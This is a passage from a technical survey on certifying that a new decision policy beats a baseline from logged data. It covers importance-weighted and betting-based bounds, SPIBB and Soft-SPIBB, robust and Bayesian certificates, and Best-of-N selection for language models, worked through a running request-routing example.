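Those values would be about right for 20 draws from the gamma distribution that Thomas and colleagues used to measure error rates. In their 100,000 trials, the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to the allowed 5% and the clipped bound's was zero. But that distribution, with shape 2 and scale 50, is a mild test because its skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, is 1.4, compared with about 770 for the weights in the ten-decision routing example. No bootstrap can resample an event that is missing from the data, so its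 good results on the gamma distribution may not carry over to long runs.

### The 2015 algorithm

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* combined these bounds with a search for a candidate policy. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories as a training set for the search and reserves the rest for one test, because importance-weighted bounds need a lot of data.

As in the later Seldonian algorithms, the search predicts the lower bound each policy would get in that test. If the predicted bound is below the required performance, the search uses it as the policy's score. Otherwise, the score is an estimate of the policy's performance. Thomas and colleagues computed this estimate with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, making the estimate biased but much less noisy. The bias cannot affect the guarantee because the final test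 does not use this estimate.

The cross-validated version limits overfitting by mixing the new policy, with weight α, into the baseline. At α = 0.5, if the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the mixed policy can take it between 20% and 70% of the time. To choose α, the algorithm divides the training set into up to 20 parts, optimises a policy on all but one part, scores it on the part left out, and repeats for each part. It keeps the α with the best average score.

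Staying close to the baseline also keeps the importance weights small. Each candidate in the table of effective sample sizes mixes the baseline with a policy that always uses route B, with α equal to 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 or 1. At α = 1/16, the company can evaluate a 20-decision candidate almost as well as a one-decision candidate, but it gets only a small part of the possible improvement.

The algorithm is safe when its final test uses the clipped bound, and what Thomas and colleagues called "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or bootstrap. In the experiments, the required performance was an estimate of the baseline's performance, which the test treated as exact.

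### What the caution cost

On mountain car, the clipped bound produced its first safe improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap needed as few as 50 in a version of the algorithm that repeats the procedure as data arrive. All 50 came from the baseline, because that version collects data with a new policy only after accepting it. In the same repeated runs, the share of wrongly accepted policies on mountain car stayed below 0.6% for all three bounds, against an allowed 5%. It was zero on a small gridworld and the advertising problem.

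A low observed error rate does not by itself show that a bound is too cautious, because even a weak test will produce few errors if the search for good policies rarely yields a bad one. The gamma experiment is better evidence of excess caution, because every bound above the true mean counted as an error and the clipped bound still had none.

An overly cautious test needs more data and delays deployment. If a test had a true error rate of 0.6% on borderline candidates when the user would accept 5%, it would need about 1.8 times as much data as necessary for 80% power. For the clipped bound on mountain car, the factor was probably much larger. If a new router would raise the success rate by two percentage points on 50,000 requests a week, the company loses about 1,000 successes for every week it waits for a certificate. Raising δ helps little with the clipped bound, because the main term in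 its margin is only 39% smaller at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0.05.

The 2015 results also depended on candidates that started from the baseline. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, used mountain car to test candidates that other algorithms had trained from logged data without starting from the baseline. In each of ten rounds, they drew 300 new trajectories, trained on 20 and tested on the rest. Two of the three learning algorithms produced policies better than the baseline. A bootstrap lower bound based on weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement. Bootstrap bounds that used an estimated model of the environment detected it for one algorithm by the fourth round. The bootstrap therefore does not always certify an improvement from 50 trajectories.

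### Bets in place of fixed bounds

All of these bounds assume that the user fixes the amount of data in advance. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that analysts instead tend to compute an interval, find it inconclusive and collect more data. The final sample size then depends on the data, and the guarantee no longer holds. Thomas and colleagues did something similar in the advertising study. After 2 million visitors the lower bound was 0.077, barely above the baseline, so they added 3 million more and computed it again.

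Newer methods let the analyst check the result after every run. One approach treats the test as a series of bets. The company starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, and each logged request multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX, where X = (W − 1)R and the stake λ is small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, X averages zero or less, so the bets are fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. At δ = 0.05, the company can therefore certify the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. To allow a tolerance ζ, it replaces X with X + ζ.

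*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), by Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, used bets to build lower and upper bounds for problems with one decision per run. The bounds hold at all sample sizes at once, yet they were not much wider than approximate intervals that are valid at only one sample size. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the approach to baselines that keep learning while they collect data. Their bounds also don't require the user to know the largest possible weight. In their example, a trial gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. Most treated patients have a weight of 5, but those in the high-risk group have a weight of 1,000, and a bound that depended on this largest weight would be far too wide. In gated deployment, a company watches the lower bound while the baseline runs and switches to the candidate when the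 bound is high enough.

Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, works out how little data any such test could need. In the two-route example, betting on X alone would take about 12,000 requests to certify the gain at ζ = 0, even with the best stake, λ = 0.025. Much of the noise comes from which route the baseline happened to pick. The company knows those probabilities exactly, so it can place a second bet on the baseline's choices at fair odds and cancel much of this noise. In practice it replaces X with

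(W − 1)(R − 0.8)

where 0.8 is a prior guess at the success rate. Since W − 1 averages zero in every environment, the average is still the candidate's gain, but the standard deviation falls from 0.91 to 0.38. The company can raise its stake to 0.125 and needs about 2,300 requests.

Doubly robust estimators work in much the same way, but replace the constant with a model's prediction of the reward for each state and action. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the action probabilities are correct.

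Wang proves that no test with the same guarantee can need fewer than ln(1/δ)/K* runs on average. K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the log to the nearest one in which the candidate is no better than the baseline. That nearest distribution can come from any environment, but it must keep the baseline's known action probabilities. In the routing example, it comes from an environment where both routes succeed 80% of the time. K* is then 0.0013 and the minimum is about 2,300 requests, so the hedged bet is already the best possible. If the baseline never takes some of the candidate's actions, K* can be zero, and certification is possible only when the candidate would still beat the baseline if each of those actions earned the worst possible reward.

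A real user has to learn the right bets from the data. In Wang's experiments on small simulated problems, a method that learned them had median stopping times between 1.13 and 1.64 times the theoretical minimum. Versions of the 2015 clipped bound, the empirical Bernstein bound and logarithmic smoothing (a 2024 method that shrinks large weights gradually) needed 9 to 52 times as many runs as Wang's method, or failed. Wang applied these older bounds at repeatedly doubled sample sizes, which increases the number of runs they need. Even so, the results suggest that the 2015 method needed much of its data because of its bound rather than the difficulty of the problem.

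### Abstaining where the evidence is thin

Better bounds help with any candidate, but a learner can also propose candidates that are easier to certify. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does this for problems with one decision between two treatments. The algorithm uses half of the training data to find the best-performing policy and all the policies that do nearly as well. It then changes each of these other policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, since the evidence there does not settle which treatment is better. Finally, it uses the other half of the data to choose among the abstaining policies, with a small bonus for abstaining.

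The algorithm makes a deployable candidate by using the baseline's choice wherever the policy abstains. The estimated difference between candidate and baseline is zero in those cases, so they add no noise to the test. Sawarni and colleagues produce one candidate for each of k bonus sizes and test each one on held-out data at risk level δ/k, since any of them might pass by luck. The algorithm returns the first candidate that passes.

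The abstaining method was compared with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using the clipped bound and one using the t-test, and with a simple method that picks the best-looking policy and tests it once. In simulations at δ = 0.05, the abstaining method kept its error rate at or below 5%. The simple method did best with 500 cases or fewer. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found larger improvements than the others, and found them more often. Its test relies on a normal approximation, so part of its advantage over the clipped bound comes from a weaker guarantee. That does not explain its advantage over the t-test version, which makes a similar assumption.

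### Best-of-N sampling in language models

Best-of-N sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a scoring model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The baseline is N = 1. A larger N helps if the scores are accurate, but it can hurt if the scoring model gives higher scores to worse responses.

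Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, choose N from a log with one rated response per prompt. Importance weighting seems impossible, because companies that sell access to a model often do not reveal how probable each response was. But the weight depends only on a response's rank. If a fraction F of the model's responses to the same prompt would score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is

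N × F^(N − 1)

For N = 4, a response at the top has a weight of 4 and a median one 0.5. The user can estimate F by generating and scoring more responses, without checking whether they are correct.

The "Safe Improvement" rule computes a lower bound on the gain for each candidate N, and lowers these bounds enough that they all hold at once with probability about 1 − α. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The chosen N is no worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − α − o(1), where the o(1) error vanishes as the log grows. The theorem does not bound this error for a log of a given size.

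Experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show that picking the N with the highest estimated performance can carry a large risk of harm. Schweisthal and colleagues used 3,973 logged prompts, α = 0.05 and values of N up to 256. In one case, with the model Qwen3.5-4B and a poor scoring model, N = 1 was the best choice. Picking by the highest estimate did harm in 73% of 100 repetitions with a doubly robust estimator and in 77% with plain importance weighting. The safe rule reduced these rates to 14% and 1%. The 14% rate is well above the intended 5%, although the average loss was only 0.19 percentage points of accuracy.

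At N = 256, the effective sample size was about 25 prompts, and the doubly robust estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. The two estimators probably differ because some highly weighted responses are missing from the log. Plain importance weighting then gives an estimate that is too low, which is the safe direction. The doubly robust estimator relies on its reward model instead, and may miss cases in which a top-scoring response is wrong.

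When the scores are good, the safe rule gives up some accuracy. With a better scoring model, always using N = 256 raised the same model's accuracy by 3.1 points, while the safe rule raised it by 2.2 points with the doubly robust estimator and only 0.4 with plain importance weighting. Allowing N = 512 in the first case raised the harm rate with the doubly robust estimator from 14% to 33%, with an effective sample size of about 10. A user of this rule should therefore set the largest permitted N before looking at the rewards, and keep it small enough that the effective sample size still supports a normal approximation.

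## Certifying through an estimated model of the environment

An analyst can also use the log to estimate how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and then calculate how the candidate would perform in that estimated environment. Unlike importance weighting, this method uses every logged step, even in long runs. But the analyst must assume that the states hold enough information for the Markov assumption to be true, which importance weighting does not require.

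### The error region

Suppose the routing company's requests pass through several desks before they are closed. In one state, the baseline sent 100 requests to desk B, which solved 60, returned 30 and lost 10. The estimated transition probabilities are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the true ones are probably somewhat different. Petrik and colleagues use a limit on the total of these differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every state and action at once:

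e = √( (2/n) × ln( |X||A|2^|X| / δ ) )

Here n is the number of times the action occurs in that state in the data, and |X| and |A| are again the numbers of states and actions. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, 100 visits give e = 0.71. Desk B's true chance of solving a request could then be as low as 0.25, with the missing 0.35 added to the chance that the request is lost. With 10,000 visits, e falls to 0.07. With 12 visits or fewer, e is above 2, the largest total difference possible, so any set of probabilities is consistent with the data.

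The error region is the set of all environments within these limits. If the candidate performs at most ζ worse than the baseline in every environment in the region, it also does so in the true environment, except with probability δ.

### Worst-case return and worst-case difference

An example shows why Petrik and colleagues objected to comparing the candidate's lowest return in the region with the baseline's highest. In the first stage of a two-stage run, the analyst knows the environment exactly, and the candidate earns 1 while the baseline earns 0. In the second, both policies take the same action, which earns +10 or −10 depending on which environment is real. The candidate's lowest return is −9 and the baseline's highest is +10, so the candidate fails the test even though it beats the baseline by 1 in both environments.

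They propose maximising the worst-case difference instead:

max over π of min over M in the region of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

They call this minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy never scores below zero. The search can therefore change the policy where the model is accurate and keep the baseline elsewhere.

Maximising the worst-case return can also produce strange policies. Laroche and colleagues tried it on a grid of 25 squares where the only reward was for reaching a far corner. The learned policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest and the model most certain, instead of moving it towards the goal.

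The policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline may have to choose actions at random. For example, one action might gain 1 over the baseline in the first of two possible environments and nothing in the second, while another gains nothing in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip gives an average gain of one half in either environment.

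The drawback of the worst-case difference is that it is hard to compute. To find the worst-case return, an algorithm can choose the worst transition probabilities separately in each state, and standard methods do this quickly. To find the worst-case difference, it has to choose one set of probabilities for both policies that makes the candidate's return as low as possible relative to the baseline's. It can't choose these separately in each state, because where both policies take the same action, a bad outcome lowers both returns. Which return falls further depends on how often each policy reaches that state, and therefore on the probabilities in other states. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst environment for one given candidate is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

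They therefore offer an approximation that assumes the model has no error in the transitions that follow the baseline's own actions. This makes the baseline's return a fixed number and the problem easy to solve. The assumption is plausible for a deterministic baseline with a long log, because all the data come from its actions. But as Laroche and colleagues point out, if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the approximation assumes the whole model is exact and gives no protection.

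### Copying the baseline where data are thin

SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, avoids the search over environments by restricting the policy. The user sets a threshold N, and the algorithm puts every state-action pair that occurs fewer than N times in the data into a bootstrapped set. It then looks for the policy with the highest return in the estimated environment, among those that take each bootstrapped action with the same probability as the baseline.

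Suppose in some state the baseline uses desks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and only A and B have enough visits. The new policy must keep C at 0.15 and D at 0.05, and it gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of A and B looks better. A variant lets the policy use C and D less often than the baseline, but never more. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that the variant is safe, although it usually did better in their experiments.

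For the original version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy loses no more than

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain)

V_max is the largest possible size of an expected return. The fraction 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 20 for a discount factor of 0.95. The estimated gain is the policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated environment. Nobody knows that gain before training, so a user who is planning ahead leaves it out and solves for the threshold:

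N = ( 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ )

If every state-action pair meets the threshold, the policy never has to copy the baseline, and an earlier result by Petrik and colleagues allows the 32 to be replaced with 8.

### What the formula requires

Scholl and colleagues applied the formula to Wet Chicken, a standard test problem in which a boat on a river earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. There are 25 positions and 5 ways to paddle, V_max is about 20 and the discount factor is 0.95. For a tolerated loss of 8 at δ = 0.05, they report a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair. The formula gives about 2.07 million; their figure corresponds to δ = 0.95. In their test of the guarantees, the baseline took each of its less favoured actions 4% of the time, so such an action would reach the 2.07 million threshold only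 after about 52 million visits to its state.

Some papers also misprint the formula. Scholl and colleagues leave out the square on V_max, although they included it in their calculation. Leaving it out would make the threshold 20 times too small in this problem. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, leave out the square on ζ in a related formula, which would make the threshold ten times too small at ζ = 0.1. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, print both squares.

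Wienhöft and colleagues also reduce the requirement. The term 2^|X| appears because an action might lead to any of the |X| states. They replace each such transition with a chain of yes-or-no steps: whether the action led to the first state, if not whether it led to the second, and so on. The chain adds artificial states, but their number enters the formula only through a logarithm, which becomes ln(8|X|²|A|²/δ). The user does not have to build the chain, because it serves only to prove the tighter bound.

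The table shows how many visits each state-action pair needs under both formulas. The first row assumes 100 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1. Each later row changes one of these values.

| Setting | Original formula (millions) | Two-successor formula (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = ζ = 0.1 | 100 | 21 |
| δ = 0.001 | 106 | 27 |
| ζ = 0.05 | 401 | 84 |
| Discount factor 0.975 | 401 | 84 |
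| 200 states | 190 | 23 |

A risk level 100 times stricter adds only 6% to the original requirement, while halving the tolerance or doubling the horizon quadruples it. Accepting a higher δ therefore barely reduces the requirement. The two-successor formula cuts the requirement in the first row by a factor of 4.8, although Wienhöft and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of about 10 for problems of this size. A second refinement, which replaces the general bound on e with an exact calculation for two outcomes, lowers the requirement to about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that these amounts are still infeasible.

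The numbers are so large because the proof allows for the maximum error at every step, always to the new policy's disadvantage. Even for a one-step routing problem with 10 types of request and 4 routes, the original formula requires 4.6 million visits for each pair of request type and route at δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01. The paired test on fresh requests needed about 1,700 requests in total to certify a router two points better than the baseline.

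### Thresholds chosen by tuning

Users therefore choose N by trial and error. Laroche and colleagues used values from 5 to 20, and Scholl and colleagues settled on 7 for Wet Chicken and 10 for a set of random problems. At N = 7 and δ = 0.05, the formula bounds the loss at about 4,350 on Wet Chicken, where returns lie between 0 and 80. On the 25-square grid, where returns lie between 0 and 1, it bounds the loss at 128 even at N = 20. These certificates are valid but uninformative, because no policy could lose that much.

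The policies perform much better than their certificates guarantee. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, computed its true performance and averaged the worst 1% of the results. If that average is above the baseline's performance, fewer than 1% of the datasets produced a policy worse than the baseline. The average stayed above the baseline for the variant of SPIBB, and also for the original version except when the threshold was low and the dataset had only 10 trajectories.

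Ordinary learning from the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions very rarely, so the data might contain only one or two examples of each. If those turned out well by chance, the learner greatly overestimated the action's value and produced a policy that relied on it. SPIBB has to copy the baseline in these cases. A method that penalised rare actions had one of the best average results, but some of its runs on small datasets were disastrous.

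SPIBB's advantage depends on the baseline. On random problems with 50 states and a nearly optimal baseline, Laroche and colleagues found that only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning was safe and better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious until it had more data. SPIBB was also less reliable when a random policy had collected the data, and thresholds of 10 or less were not completely safe in that setting with at most 20 trajectories.

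Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions on each of two problems and found a similar pattern. Methods that penalise uncertain actions had the best average performance, while methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, mostly had the best results in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

These experiments are good evidence that a threshold of about 10 prevents most disasters in small problems of this kind. They measure real error rates, but only in environments the researchers could simulate. As with a tuned δ, a company can use a tuned SPIBB to produce a candidate policy, as long as it then certifies that policy on fresh data.

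### Soft-SPIBB and its repaired guarantee

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. At N = 10, the policy must copy the baseline on a pair with nine visits but may change freely on one with eleven. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget ε for policy changes in each state:

sum over actions of e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

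A change counts for more when the error e is large, so the policy can make small changes to uncertain actions and large changes to well-known ones.

Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that their Soft-SPIBB algorithms were provably safe. Their proof assumed that uncertainty does not grow much from one step to the next, meaning that the average error at the next state and action is at most κ times the present error, for some κ below 1/γ.

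Scholl and colleagues found a simple environment in which this assumption is false. One state leads with equal probability to any of n final states. If the data contain 1,000 visits to the first state, each final state gets only about 1,000/n of them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so it is at least √n times as large at the final states. For any discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough to violate the assumption. They also tested the assumption on random problems, and for discount factors above 0.6 they never found a baseline and dataset that satisfied it everywhere.

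They repaired the guarantee by building on another theorem from the same paper, which needs no such assumption but adds a condition on the policy. In every state, the new policy must choose actions that look at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the returns that followed those actions in the data. Nadjahi and colleagues had judged actions by their values in the estimated model, but the inequality behind the proof applies to averages of independent observations. With the correction, the loss is at most

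εG_max / (1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. The returns for each state-action pair have to be independent, which overlapping stretches of one long run are not. In tests with tuned settings, the repaired algorithm did almost as well as the original.

The new bound needs far less data than SPIBB's because it requires accurate action values rather than accurate probabilities for every next state. The term 2^|X| disappears, leaving

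e = √( (2/n) × ln( 2|X||A| / δ ) )

On Wet Chicken, G_max is 40, so a budget of 0.01 fixes the tolerated loss at 8. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 visits to each of two actions, the policy can move about 11% of its choices from one to the other. Switching completely requires about 810,000 visits to each action.

Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired algorithm with settings that made its guarantee meaningful. The table shows the average performance in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, each with a million steps of data. The baseline's performance was 29.5. The last two columns use the formula for e above, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and a version based on Maurer and Pontil's bound.

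| δ | Tolerated loss | Guaranteed performance | Worst 1%, Hoeffding | Worst 1%, Maurer and Pontil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 21.5 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 33.2 |

Making δ ten times stricter lowered performance by at most 0.5 points. Halving the budget, and with it the tolerated loss, lowered performance by 1.2 and 2.2 points. As with SPIBB's threshold, the tolerance affects performance far more than the risk level does. The guarantees held in every run, and even the worst 1% of runs were far above the guaranteed level, so the bounds are still much too conservative.

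DUIPI, which estimates the variance of each action's value, did better. With a million steps, its guaranteed performance was 37.6 and its worst 1% averaged 38.0. It was the only method in this test to certify an improvement over the baseline rather than a limited loss. However, its guarantee relies on an approximate variance and assumes that action values are normally distributed. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it only reproduced the baseline with the random choices removed.

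### What known structure saves

A user often knows something about the environment before seeing data. Petrik and colleagues tested their approximate method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The physics of charging is well understood, so they only had to estimate how prices move among 10 levels, not the transitions for all 1,000 state-action pairs.

Engelen and colleagues use a weaker kind of knowledge, that certain unknown probabilities are equal. A robot on ice may have the same chance of slipping on every square, even if nobody knows that chance. Their method, parametric SPIBB, pools the data from all pairs that share the same probabilities and applies the threshold to the pooled count. Ten squares with 20 visits each can then pass a threshold of 200 together.

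Before looking at the data, they also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the user can guarantee by acting differently, since no optimal policy takes such an action. A more thorough version of this check was impractical because one solver took six hours to examine a single state-action pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

Both methods greatly reduced the data needed on problems that had the relevant structure. Over 1,024 repetitions per problem, pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on a grid problem and on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions cut it by about the same factor on two other problems but had no effect on the remaining three.

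Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate affects many states. In three of the five problems, some policies did worse than the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling than without it. Engelen and colleagues tried raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors, which suppressed these losses and kept most of the savings. They note that all the losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but in rock-paper-scissors at a threshold of 200, ζ was 41.36, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 40, since scores range from −20 to 20 over a game. At 1,000 it was 19.09, which rules out the worst outcomes. The guarantee also requires the pooled probabilities to be equal, so the certificate may be false if the user is wrong about the ice.

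### Changing only a few decisions

Changing the policy in fewer states also reduces the data needed. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that, in each state, considers only actions that occur there at least N times in the data and whose estimated value is at least that of the current behaviour. States with at least one such action are called decision points. In all other states, the algorithm returns "defer" and leaves the choice to the current decision-maker. Its guarantee depends on N and the data, and does not weaken as the number of states and actions grows.

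The method can still learn from rarely visited states. Suppose doctors have often given a treatment after which patients end up in many different conditions, each rare. A method that penalises every rare state would reject the treatment, even if patients usually did well. Sharma and colleagues instead estimate what happens between one decision point and the next, which uses all the outcomes that followed the treatment without requiring a reliable estimate for each rare condition.

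The algorithm also does not need the baseline's action probabilities, because when it defers a decision, a doctor decides as usual. SPIBB has to copy those probabilities, and Sharma and colleagues report that it performs much worse when it has to estimate them. Simão and colleagues had found only a slight loss, so the size of the loss probably depends on the problem. Evaluating the finished policy still requires the current decision-makers, for example in a silent trial that records the algorithm's recommendations without acting on them. With only a few recommended changes, a clinician can review each one before anyone adopts it.

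## Computing a Bayesian certificate

A Bayesian certificate weights each environment by how plausible it is, whereas a robust method has to allow for the worst environment in its error region, however implausible. The analyst chooses a prior over environments, updates it on the data, draws many environments from the posterior, and computes how the candidate and the baseline would perform in each one. The candidate is certified if its loss relative to the baseline exceeds ζ in at most a fraction δ of the draws.

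### Drawing environments

On each request in the routing company's paired test, the candidate does better than the baseline, worse or the same, so an environment in this test is three probabilities that add up to 1. The usual prior for these probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number for each outcome. If all three numbers are 1, every combination of probabilities is equally likely. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, points out that this prior is convenient because the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution. Its numbers are the prior's plus the observed counts, so the company's posterior is Dirichlet(271, 231, 1501).

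One draw from the posterior might be 0.139, 0.112 and 0.749, an environment where the candidate gains 2.7 points. Out of 10,000 draws, the candidate gains in about 9,640 and loses more than one point in about 40. The probability that the gain is positive is therefore about 0.96, so the candidate qualifies for a certificate at δ = 0.05 with either ζ = 0 or ζ = 0.01.

When a run has many steps, the analyst needs a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, and each draw samples from all of them. Both policies must be evaluated on the same draw. In the two-stage example from the previous section, where the second stage adds +10 or −10 to both returns, the candidate is 1 better in every draw and passes. If the analyst compared the candidate's return in one draw with the baseline's return in another, the candidate would often appear to be 19 worse.

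The count has a simulation error. If the true posterior probability is p, the share found in M independent draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). At p = 0.96, this is 0.002 with 10,000 draws and 0.02 with 100. With only 100 draws, the routing candidate would miss its certificate at ζ = 0 about 16% of the time by chance. Extra draws take only computing time, so this error is easy to avoid, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 2,000 requests.

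### Flat and hierarchical priors

A flat prior can influence the result more than it seems to. The desk received 100 requests, solved 60, returned 30 and lost 10. If those are the only possible outcomes, a flat prior gives Dirichlet(61, 31, 11), and the desk's expected chance of solving a request is 0.59. If the model instead has 25 states and the analyst assigns a 1 to each as a possible next state, the prior adds 25 imaginary requests to the 100 real ones. The expected chance of solving a request falls to 0.49, and 18% of the probability goes to next states that never occurred in the data. Assigning 1/25 to each state would add only one imaginary request in total.

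Independent priors also prevent the analyst from using data on one state to learn about another. A hierarchical prior treats related quantities as draws from a common distribution, with a centre and spread estimated from the data. Suppose the candidate's gains on different types of request vary around an average of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2. One type has only 20 test requests and a measured gain of 10 points, with a standard error of 11. The hierarchical estimate for that type is 2.2 points, because 20 requests are weak evidence that it is unusual. Engelen and colleagues' pooling required the shared probabilities to be exactly equal, while a hierarchical prior only requires them to be similar.

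Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, consider hierarchical models more practical because they can generalise across states even when there are far fewer observations than states. The posterior of such a model rarely has a simple formula, so analysts sample from it with programs such as Stan or JAGS. Successive samples are usually correlated, so 10,000 of them may give no more information than a far smaller number of independent draws.

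### How the prior and the tolerance interact

The company's flat prior gives almost even odds that the two routers differ by more than 30 points. Nobody who has tested routers would believe that. A more realistic prior is a normal distribution for the gain, centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The posterior is then also normal, and its mean is an average of the prior mean m and the measured gain g, weighted by their precision:

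posterior mean = (m/s² + g/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s² + 1/e²)

Here s is the prior's standard deviation and e is the standard error of the test. With m = 0, s = 0.01, g = 0.02 and e = 0.0112, the posterior mean is 0.9 points and the posterior standard deviation is 0.75 points. The prior has as much influence as about 2,500 requests on which the routers performed equally well on average.

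The table shows the results for five priors, with centres and standard deviations in points.

| Prior for the gain | Loss under 1 point, before the test | Gain positive, after the test | Loss under 1 point, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | – | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Centre 0, s.d. 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.994 |
| Centre 0, s.d. 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.998 |
| Centre −1, s.d. 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
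| Centre −2, s.d. 1 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

At ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05, the candidate passes only with the flat prior. At the company's tolerance of ζ = 0.01, or 10 extra failures per 1,000 requests, it passes with every prior except the last. The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal if the company accepts no loss, and much less at its current tolerance.

The prior in the third row, centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, treats both large gains and large losses as unlikely. It is the most sceptical of the zero-centred priors about gains, but it also puts the probability that the loss is under one point at 0.98 before the test, so the company could certify any candidate at ζ = 0.01 without collecting data. A company that reports a Bayesian certificate should report the prior probability next to the posterior one, so that readers can see how much of the assurance came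 from the test.

### The percentile criterion

So far the candidate has been fixed. Delage and Mannor proposed using the posterior to choose the policy as well. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy π with the highest guaranteed return y:

maximise y over π and y, subject to P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

This maximises the median return when δ = 0.5 and the worst-case return when δ = 0. To certify improvement, the analyst replaces the return with the gain over the baseline and requires y to be at least −ζ.

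To find y for a single fixed candidate with 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the analyst sorts the gains and takes the 500th lowest. For the routing candidate, y is about +0.16 points under the flat prior and −0.34 points under the normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. Under the normal prior, the candidate would have been certified at any tolerance of 0.34 points or more.

Searching over all policies is much harder, because changing the policy can change which environments make up the worst 5%. Mannor reports that the problem is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. It becomes tractable if the uncertainty about rewards is normally distributed. For uncertain transitions, Mannor describes an approximation that works for about 1,000 states and gets closer to the true optimum as data accumulate on the least-tried actions.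 *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) says the same work solves the case of independent Dirichlet priors efficiently, which is a stronger claim than Mannor makes.

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz replace the posterior with a finite list of possible environments and solve the problem by integer programming and heuristics. They apply the method to stocking relief supplies during a slow disaster such as a famine, where the percentile is the budget that will cover the expected costs with a chosen probability.

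With neural networks, an exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, as *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes for high-dimensional environments. A common substitute, which *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also uses, is to train an ensemble of models on the same data and treat each as one posterior draw. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) points out that N models allow only N levels of caution. An ensemble therefore needs at least 20 models to represent δ = 0.05, but 20 are too few to check that limit reliably. Suppose the posterior probability of an unacceptable loss is 10%, twice the limit. Even if the 20 models were true posterior draws, the candidate would pass 39% of the time, because at most one model would show such a loss.

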